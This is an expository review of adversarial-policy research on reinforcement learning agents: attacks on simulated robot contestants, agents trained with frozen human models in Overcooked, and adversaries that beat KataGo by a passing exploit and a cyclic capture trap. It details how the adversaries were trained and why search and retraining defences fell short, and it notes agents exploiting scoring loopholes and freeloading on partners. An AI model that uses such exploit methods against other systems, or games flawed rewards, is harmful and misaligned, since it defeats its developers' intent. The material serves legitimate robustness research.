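Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated this test with adversaries they had trained by the same method. Masking raised the victim's share of wins and draws from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. The small gain in Sumo Humans would make sense if the kneeling wrestler wins largely by being stable. However, a blind wrestler also has trouble finding its opponent, which could cancel out any benefit of masking.

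The two runners in the masking experiment also can't be ranked by skill, because the one that sees its opponent does better than the masked one against the normal blocker but worse against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues had expected these games to be mostly transitive, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the runner had not learned when to ignore its opponent.

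Unfamiliarity with opponents on the ground does not seem enough to explain the victims' losses in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. The random and limp opponents look roughly as strange as the adversary, yet they won less than 1% of these games. In Kick and Defend, however, they won as many as 30% to 50% of games. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of the adversary's success in this game may come from unfamiliarity, or from kickers that often miss anyway.

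The researchers also recorded the activations of the victim's policy network (the outputs of its internal units) while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. They then used the model to calculate how probable the victim's activations were in new games against the same opponent and against others. The adversary produced the least probable activations. Other normal opponents produced activations about as probable as those from new games against the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans.

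The victim's improbable activations confirm that its network was in an unusual state, but they don't explain why it fell. Its activations were only slightly more probable against a random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary must have found particular unusual states that lead to a fall.

The adversary apparently doesn't need to watch the victim to beat it. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) blinded the blockers instead of the runner in You Shall Not Pass. The normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, while the win rate of an adversary trained with the method of Gleave and colleagues fell only from 56% to 48%. So the adversary seems to follow a mostly fixed routine that often topples this runner whatever the runner does.

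Gleave told Filan his guess about why the kicker falls. During self-play, a kicker may learn to predict where a goalkeeper will dive from the direction its body faces, and adjust its step accordingly. An adversary that twists its limbs far beyond the normal range could make this adjustment so large that the kicker loses its balance. Gleave added that nobody understood the mechanism well.

If the attack works through the victim's observations, it should get easier when the adversary controls more of them. Gleave and colleagues compared the two sumo games, where the opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. The adversary won much less often with ants. However, an ant also has a lower centre of mass and can stand without constant corrections, while a humanoid is always close to falling, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the result. Filan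 suggested matching an ant against a humanoid, which might have helped, but OpenAI had released no victims trained for such a match.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

The adversary beat the runner 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the blocker the runner had trained with. The runner and that blocker therefore had not reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no other blocker could have won more often. Gleave and colleagues also tried starting the attack from one of OpenAI's trained opponents instead of from random movements. This opponent already won often, but Gleave told Filan that further training didn't improve it. The two sides had evidently settled into a local equilibrium, in which neither could gain from a small change to its policy, although a completely different policy could gain a lot.

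Standard self-play is unlikely to find such a policy. It updates both sides after a short stretch of training, so neither has time to find a best response to the other. The two sides may also share a weakness that neither learns to exploit. The adversary, by contrast, trained for 20 million steps against a victim whose policy was fixed. Gleave said that if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and play him again, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. He also suspected that many updates in self-play just exploit a silly flaw in the current opponent.

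### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker at random in each game, kept most of its ability, though the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before.

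The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner, but they now won by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this hopeful because the defence had apparently stopped attacks that work purely by confusing the victim. However, it had done so for only one round, and the runner was no harder to beat overall. Researchers later ran more rounds of defence and attack with Go programs.

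Later robot experiments showed the same drawback of training against the adversary alone. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) retrained a runner until it won more than 95% of its games against their adversary, but it then won only 16.3% against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues retrained their runner on a mix of adversarial and normal games. It won 93% against the adversary and 59% against a normal blocker, compared with 60% against the blocker before retraining.

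The protection also depends on how strong the attack used in training is. Guo and colleagues retrained an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II against an older kind of adversary. The agent then won or drew 87% of games against that adversary, but only 4% against a stronger one. An agent retrained against the stronger adversary did well against both. All of these tests used known adversaries, so they don't show how the agents would do against a new one. In 2023, *PATROL*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

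### Stronger attacks and lower estimates

Wu and colleagues thought PPO was poorly suited to the attack because it trains an agent to win without directing it to the victim's weaknesses. They trained one network to predict the victim's actions and another to predict its next observation. They used these networks to estimate how strongly the victim's action depended on the adversary at each moment, and gave the adversary an extra incentive to change the victim's actions when that dependence was strong. Their adversary won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass. When they ran the original method, it won just above 50%, far below the published 86%.

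Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of random starting points. They reported the average of eight training runs, while the 86% came from the best of five. An attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best, so the 86% is a fair lower bound on how badly the victim can lose. The average is a better guide to what a single attempt will achieve, and it was barely above the normal blocker's 47%. Another reproduction, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported 71% with newer software, again with an adversary that fell to the ground and moved seemingly at random.

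Guo and colleagues changed the goal of training. Their adversary maximises the difference between its own expected reward and the victim's:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;\big[V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v)-V_v(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v)\big].$$

In a strictly zero-sum game, $V_v=-V_\alpha$, so the difference $V_\alpha-V_v$ is twice the adversary's own reward, and maximizing either gives the same best policy. Many games don't have zero-sum rewards during training. A draw in sumo gives both wrestlers the same penalty, and a StarCraft player gets small rewards for collecting resources, which does little harm to its opponent. In StarCraft II, the new method won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the old one. The victim was a network that Guo and colleagues had trained themselves on a small practice map, where it beat the game's built-in bots more than 94% of the time.

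It is doubtful whether the StarCraft adversary wins by confusing its victim. When Guo and colleagues masked the victim, it won or drew 98% of its games against the adversary trained by the old method, but only 24% against the new one. They describe the new adversary as gathering resources to build an army and then disrupting the victim's preparations, which sounds like ordinary good play.

In Sumo Ants, their adversary exploited the rules. Under OpenAI's original scoring, which Guo and colleagues kept, a match is a draw if a robot falls without having touched its opponent. The adversary learned to jump to the ground at once, and avoided losing in about 88% of games. Masking the victim made practically no difference. Presumably the trick would work against any opponent that doesn't reach the adversary in time, so it reveals a flaw in the scoring and very little about the victim. (Gleave and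 colleagues had changed this rule so that the robot that fell would lose, because they wanted to count attacks that work without contact.)

Bui and colleagues added a network that learns to imitate the victim and gives the adversary a prediction of the victim's next move. They compared the three methods on the same victims. The figures in brackets include draws.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
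|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

The newer attacks exploited the humanoid victims more successfully, so the first attack had underestimated how exploitable they were. The improvement from imitation is largest in Sumo Humans, where the adversary kneels more steadily and dodges attacks, so some of the improvement may again come from better wrestling. No method won more than 10% of games in Sumo Ants, and the two newer ones mostly drew.

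### How good the victims were

All of these victims may simply have been weak players. The kickers failed to score in up to half of their attempts against a goalkeeper that moved at random or not at all, which suggests they were far from mastering the game. A humanoid robot also has to keep its balance, so one bad movement can lose the game. A board game player doesn't have this problem, and a stronger robot controller might not have it either.

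Gleave largely accepted this. He told Filan that the robots were "pretty good kickers, but they're not about to win the World Cup", and that nobody had yet attacked a program like AlphaGo, which had beaten top human players. He suspected that a neural network playing at that level without search would still be vulnerable. He thought a program that also searches ahead would be much harder to fool, because it would have to choose a bad move even after examining the consequences. Attacks on superhuman Go programs tested both guesses from 2022 onwards.

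## 2019 to 2026: Frozen models of people in cooperative games

The attacks on simulated robots took place in contests, where one side's gain was the other's loss. A simulated user is a partner, so games in which two players share one score are a closer comparison. Frozen partners look considerably better in these games, because agents that trained with a frozen imitation of people were better teammates for real people than agents that trained by self-play.

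### The kitchen game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

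There are five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job. Coordination Ring is a loop that both cooks have to walk in the same direction. Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is faster than carrying them around it.

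Human mistakes matter more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that assumes the human plays perfectly. In a zero-sum game, the agent picks the option worth at least 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a game with a shared score, it picks the option that should bring 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible result, because the human doesn't do their part.

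### Training with an imitation of people

For each kitchen, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people and split them in half. They trained a neural network on each half to predict a person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. One network became the frozen training partner, much like a fine-tuned simulator of conversation users. The other, the "proxy human", stood in for people during tests.

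Carroll and colleagues then trained an agent with PPO, treating the frozen imitation network's actions as part of the environment, which reduced the game to a single-agent problem as described earlier. For comparison, they trained agents by self-play and in a population of three that learned together. Both kinds scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the proxy human, and struggled to match even the imitation network. The agent trained with the imitation network did much better with the proxy human.

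The advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The researchers got that result after excluding games in which participants made no effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable for measuring teamwork, but people who test an agent's limits are also real users, and a model trained on cooperative games is unlikely to resemble them.

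Carroll and colleagues suspect the gap narrowed because people adapt. A person soon notices that a self-play agent sticks to a particular route and steps out of its way, which the proxy human can't do. The simulated and human results also aren't quite comparable, because the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and updated only the simulated results.

These findings are compatible with *Deal or No Deal*, where reinforcement learning against a frozen imitator made a negotiator do worse with people. A frozen human model can be a better training partner than a copy of the agent, and the agent can still learn bad habits from it. Lewis and colleagues compared their negotiator with the imitator it started from, while the kitchen study compared its agent with self-play and didn't test the imitation network with people.

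### Why a flawed model can still help

Suppose a frozen model $u$ never misjudges how well a policy would do with people $h$ by more than $\varepsilon$ points, so that $|J(\pi,u)-J(\pi,h)|\le\varepsilon$ for every policy $\pi$. Let $\pi_u$ be the best policy with the model and $\pi_h$ the best policy with people. Then

$$J(\pi_u,h)\;\ge\;J(\pi_u,u)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\pi_h,u)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\pi_h,h)-2\varepsilon .$$

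The policy trained with the model therefore falls short of the best possible policy by at most $2\varepsilon$. Self-play also relies on a model of people, but it uses a copy of the agent, which is usually a worse model. When Carroll and colleagues used each program to predict what people had done in the human study, the imitation networks did reasonably well and the self-play agents did poorly.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent uses only the upper of two pots, so it waits for soup from that pot while the human fills the lower one. In Coordination Ring, its play usually relies on everyone walking the same way round, and it keeps colliding with a person who goes the other way. The agent trained with the human model uses both pots and tends to follow the person's choice of route when it carries onions.

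A shared score also removes one reason for exploitation, since a cook gains nothing by making its partner drop an onion, whereas an adversarial blocker gains when the runner falls. The learner can still rely on habits that the model has and people lack, such as endless patience. The inequality does not rule this out, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the model's largest error on any policy, and training favours policies that score higher with the model than with people.

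### Signs of overfitting to the human model

The kitchen study contains some evidence of such reliance. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well and let the model earn the points alone. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the human model. But in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the final policy still left most of the work to its partner.

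The researchers also trained an agent directly with the proxy human, to see how much a perfect model of the test partner would help. This agent scored higher with the proxy than the one trained with the other network. The two networks had learned from halves of the same collection of games, so even a modest difference between models lowered the score. Either network presumably differs more from a real person than from the other network.

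A planning program failed most dramatically. It used an exact model of its partner's behaviour to search for a nearly optimal plan, and did well when the model was right. When it planned with one imitation network but played with the other, it and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. This happened partly because the researchers had made both players deterministic to keep the search manageable, so a little randomness might have freed them.

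Carroll and colleagues warn that an imitation model becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that reinforcement learning "will exploit" this. They suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the model on those games. They tested only finished agents with people, so their results show that agents depended on the model, but not whether scores with people fell during training as the training score kept rising.

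### Many frozen partners instead of one

The next step was to train agents without human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called Fictitious Co-Play. First, 32 agents learn by self-play, each from a different random starting point. The researchers keep three frozen versions of each agent: one untrained, one that earns about half the agent's final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then learns the best response to this pool of 96. It has a memory, and because its partners can't adapt to it, it has to work out during each game whom it is playing with.

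The weak partners mattered most. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens, with an unfamiliar model trained to imitate people and with untrained partners.

| Training pool | With imitation of people | With untrained partners |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three versions each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| The same, with varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| 32 agents, fully trained versions only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
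| Fully trained versions only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

The number of agents in the training pool mattered less. An agent trained with a pool of only four agents, with three versions of each, still reached 8.4 soups when paired with a model that imitates people, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 expert partners. Increasing the pool from 32 agents to 128 added almost nothing. Training only with experts that cook efficiently apparently doesn't prepare an agent for a partner who stands still or wanders about.

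In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of three alternatives (p < 0.001 in each case): an agent trained by self-play, an agent from a population of 32 that learned together, and an agent trained with a frozen human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though only slightly over the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047).

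The agent trained with the human model again beat self-play. But the number of soups it delivered did not differ significantly from that of agents trained in a population, whereas in 2019 such an agent had beaten population training. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the earlier population of three was too small to stay varied. Their human model learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so their results don't prove that human data is useless. They propose combining the approaches, and cite a 2021 experiment in which training with several imitation models made agents more robust when playing with unfamiliar programs.

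A large pool of training partners can still fail to represent how some people play. Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximise the game's own score, but people may have other preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran the method in a kitchen game where onion soup is more efficient but tomato soup also counts. The whole pool learned to make onion soup, and the resulting agent spoiled a partner's tomato soup by adding onions.

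To fix this, they gave some partners in the pool hidden rewards, for instance for picking up tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 points and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 16. In a trial with 60 people across five kitchens, the new agent averaged 383 points in a kitchen with several recipes, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 317.

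Yu and colleagues also found that Carroll and colleagues' imitation networks reproduce only a narrow part of what people do. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' agent and one trained with a different kind of varied pool both scored between 107 and 111 points with these networks, but the first did significantly better with people. Scores with a frozen human model can therefore be a poor guide to which agent is the better teammate, whatever the model's value for training.

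Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Paired with the same imitation networks in Asymmetric Advantages, Yu and colleagues' own version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 283 from one starting position and 204 from the other. The best previously published results by any method were 141 and 85.

### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the kitchen game tests coordination at all. They trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more, starting their practice games from positions that had arisen when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it could not develop shared habits with an unfamiliar partner.

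| Kitchen | Self-play: with itself | Self-play: with strangers | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with strangers mostly because they end up in positions they have never seen, not because their habits are incompatible. This fits the results in Forced Coordination well, since the loss there falls from 61 points to 8. It fits the results in Coordination Ring less well, since a loss of 71 points out of 118 remains. That kitchen has two incompatible directions of travel, so some of the remaining loss may come from conflicting habits.

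The critique makes it less clear why a frozen human model helps. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their imitation network helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training and planning had not solved the problem. The varied starts and the large benefit of untrained partners in Fictitious Co-Play make this explanation more plausible. I would guess that both the variety of situations and the resemblance to people contribute, but no experiment here separates them.

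An agent's success with unfamiliar partners trained in the same way is weak evidence that it will play well with people. Gessler and colleagues themselves played with the agents released by Carroll and colleagues, including the one trained with the human model, in Cramped Room, a kitchen where the scores suggest that coordination is no problem. A few plates left on different counters were enough to make the agents stand in corners or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

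OvercookedV2 is a harder version of Overcooked in which cooks see only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which soup to make. Those layouts are closer to a conversation, where the user knows the goal and the assistant has to find it out. In one layout, self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with partners they hadn't trained with, since the game deducts points for wrong deliveries. Fictitious Co-Play did best with unfamiliar partners in four of the six new layouts but never averaged more than 46 points. Its pool of training partners was fairly small, so a larger one might do better.

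### Difficult partners that don't sabotage

Random variety is a slow way to find an agent's weaknesses. In a competitive game, one can train an adversary to look for them, but in a cooperative game, a partner trained to lower the shared score will sabotage the work, for example by blocking a corridor or refusing to cook. The agent learns nothing useful from this because no teammate could have done better.

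Researchers have tried to prevent sabotage by also rewarding the adversarial partner for doing well with a copy of itself. According to *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), such partners can learn a secret handshake. A partner makes a distinctive move at the start, cooperates if it gets the right response, and otherwise sabotages the game. It then scores well with its copy and badly with everyone else, without having found any real weakness in them.

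Their method, GOAT, limits what the adversary can do. They first record 100,000 games between simulated cooks that cooperate, and train a generative model on them. This model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner with a particular style of play. They then freeze the model, so the adversary can only choose the 16 numbers. It can search for difficult partners but can't invent a new form of sabotage, at least if the model has learned only cooperative play.

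The adversary maximises regret, the difference between what a partner $\pi_P$ achieves with its own copy and what it achieves with the learning agent $\pi_C$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_P,\pi_C)=V(\pi_P,\pi_P)-V(\pi_P,\pi_C).$$

A partner that does nothing also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing it. This second safeguard was necessary even though the generative model had learned from cooperative games. When Chaudhary and colleagues set the adversary only to minimise the shared score, it kept choosing poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The agent trained this way also did worse when paired with a model that imitates people.

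In a study with 40 people, each person played one round with each of six agents. The most informative comparison is between GOAT and GAMMA, the best earlier method, which draws partners from the same kind of generative model but without an adversary. Their scores did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit, perhaps because both were close to the maximum. In a more complex kitchen that allows onion or tomato soup, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA.

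The size of that gain is more informative than its reported p-value of about $10^{-16}$. That value is surprisingly small for so few games, which may mean that the observations in the test weren't independent.

Freezing serves a different purpose here than in the earlier experiments. The partner that the agent meets keeps changing, but the adversary can only choose partners that the frozen generative model can produce. The drawback is that the agent never practises with anyone else. The model learned from simulated cooks, so it may lack human habits that none of them had. It also omits, by design, people who deliberately get in the way, like those whose games Carroll and colleagues excluded.

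### New partners in new kitchens

Most of these agents trained in the same kitchens where they later played with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained eight agents by self-play across automatically generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent in generated kitchens with 18 frozen partners, the three versions of six of those agents. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's move.

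The researchers did not train their agent in the five original kitchens. When paired there with unfamiliar agents and with imitations of people, it still scored higher on average than methods that had trained in each of those kitchens. In another 100 new kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely.

In the human study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

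More varied partners are probably not the main reason. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, their pool scored 0.30, about the same as the pool for Fictitious Co-Play (0.31) and lower than two pools designed for variety (0.34 and 0.43). Varied environments alone weren't enough either. In a simpler game where two agents must meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play across many environments earned about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar. Removing the prediction task also lowered scores with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked.

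The new agent seems to adjust to its partner. The researchers could estimate from its internal activity, better than chance, whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the estimate improved as the game went on. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent put its last onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it walked to a pot that already held two onions, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The estimates also loosely matched how much Overcooked experience human players reported.

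The human study included neither GOAT nor an agent trained with a model of people, so it does not show whether human data would still improve an agent already trained with varied partners and kitchens.

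## 2022 to 2023: Beating superhuman Go programs with bad Go

None of the frozen partners so far was outstanding at its game, so they might have been exploitable only because they were weak. Wang and colleagues, including Gleave and Dennis from the robot study, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This tested both of Gleave's guesses from 2020, that a strong network would be vulnerable without search and that search would make it much harder to exploit.

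A board position that Dennis had put together for KataGo inspired the project. In one hand-made position of this kind, black can win with a simple rule of connecting two of its groups whenever white plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides from that position, it loses 40% of the games as black. However, such a position is unlikely to arise in a real game, so it doesn't help anyone beat KataGo. To beat it, an opponent has to steer the game towards a blunder using only legal moves.

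### The rules and the victim

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the usual computer scoring, each side gets a point for every one of its stones on the board and for every empty intersection in a region that borders only its own stones. White gets a few extra points because black moves first.

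KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Without search, KataGo simply plays from the move probabilities. With search, it builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and each position it examines counts as a visit. From a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

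$$\bar V(c)+k\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)} .$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average rating of the positions examined after that move, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and $k$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked out well so far, and the second favours high-probability moves that the search has hardly tried. A similar calculation picks the opponent's replies, but favours those that are bad for KataGo.

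KataGo learned through self-play. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its win estimate towards the actual results. A better network improves the search, which provides better training data.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network at the time played like a weak professional when it didn't use search, and was superhuman beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits they put its Elo rating, a measure of strength based on match results, at about 4,500, while the best human player had 3,845. They estimated KataGo's rating from a chain of matches between programs, assuming that strength is transitive. Their own results undermine that assumption, but the margin is large enough that KataGo was probably still superhuman at 512 visits.

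### Training against a frozen KataGo

The adversary starts as a small network with random weights and trains by playing against a frozen KataGo. It learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also searches ahead, so it must predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program can use its own network for this because the opponent is a copy. Wang and colleagues instead have the adversary's search query KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn, and sample a reply from the probabilities the network returns. In the notation for a frozen partner, the search draws $a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$ and plans in the resulting single-player game. This requires more access than the robot adversaries had. The attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone who downloads KataGo can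 do, but doesn't need to see its weights.

The prediction is exact only if KataGo plays without search. Even when KataGo examines thousands of positions before each move, the adversary plans as if it did not search. A more accurate version of the method repeats KataGo's whole search each time it predicts a move, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers mostly used the faster version and gave the adversary 600 visits per move.

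A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, so it needs easier opponents first. The adversary began with an old version of KataGo, published by the program's developers, and moved to a stronger version each time it won more than half of its games. The second of the two adversaries then faced the strongest network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. Each opponent stayed frozen during its stage. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method teaches a network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

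### Winning by passing

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, apart from a few weak stones scattered there. KataGo could easily capture these stones but passes instead. The adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets the points in its corner, while KataGo gets almost nothing for the large empty areas elsewhere because they border stones of both colours.

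This adversary won 99.9% of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

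A small amount of search largely stops the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. An adversary using the more accurate prediction of KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16. The first version of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches and got the lower figures. So the first attack confirmed Gleave's guess about networks without search and seemed to confirm the one about search.

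### Is it a real win?

Some Go players thought the result was a technicality, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won these games by a wide margin if they had been scored that way. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass sooner as a courtesy to human opponents, and some people suspected that these settings had caused the losses.

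Wang and colleagues had turned those settings off. KataGo had also trained on the rules it lost under, and its network receives the scoring rules as part of its input. No other rule set was more common in its training. KataGo's author estimated that these rules made up anywhere from a few percent to 20% of the training data, depending on whether one counts nearly identical rule sets.

The critics are right that the trick has little to do with skill at Go. A scripted program that placed random stones near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as white against KataGo without search. But the weakness is still in KataGo's network rather than the rules, because the trick fails under the same rules when KataGo searches a little further ahead.

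The dispute matters less because the researchers then blocked the trick by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside completely safe territory. This "defended" KataGo was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both had 2,048 visits, and it beat the first adversary in every game. Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack from the beginning.

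### The circular trap

The second adversary, the cyclic adversary, beats KataGo by capturing stones, so the result would be the same under human scoring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, from FAR AI, a research organisation where several members of the team worked, goes through one game move by move. The adversary starts with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo's network already estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary begins a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a ring.

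From move 74, the adversary encloses this ring from the outside, which takes more than 100 moves. KataGo could save the ring until move 189, and someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move, but KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

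| Adversary | KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Original | No search | 99.9% | 1,048 |
| Passing | Defended | No search | 0% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Defended | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Cyclic | Original | No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Defended | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Cyclic | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
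| Cyclic | Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two results come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Even so, at 10 million visits KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, while the adversary still had only 600 visits.

The cyclic adversary took far more compute to train than the first one. It used the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, although it played less than 2% as many games. Most of this compute went to KataGo's search, since an opponent with 100,000 visits has to run those visits in every training game. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, already won 94% of its games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits.

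Testing the cyclic adversary on the original KataGo as well was a useful precaution, because the defence had introduced a weakness of its own. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones. The right choice is to pass, but the defended KataGo usually isn't allowed to. When the researchers trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the defended version but lost to the original.

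### Why search doesn't prevent the blunder

Gleave's second guess was partly right. The cyclic adversary won more than 95% of its games against KataGo without search after about 200 million training steps, and needed another 300 million to win reliably against KataGo at 4,096 visits. After about 220 million steps, it was capturing large groups that were low on liberties, only some of which were rings. This method worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The adversary then switched to rings, and later to rings that KataGo had to save several moves in advance.

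More visits help KataGo somewhat. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, mostly at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But when the expert chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the fully trained adversary at 1 million visits, KataGo still picked a losing move in all five with 1 billion visits.

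The search formula suggests that this happens because the search relies on the network both to suggest moves and to rate the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe, it gives similar ratings whether KataGo defends the ring or plays elsewhere. The search is then unlikely to give defensive moves many visits unless one of its lines reaches the capture itself. Traps that take longer to close should therefore need more search to detect, and the adversary did learn to set longer ones. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million visits (p = 0.014, 25 games in each group).

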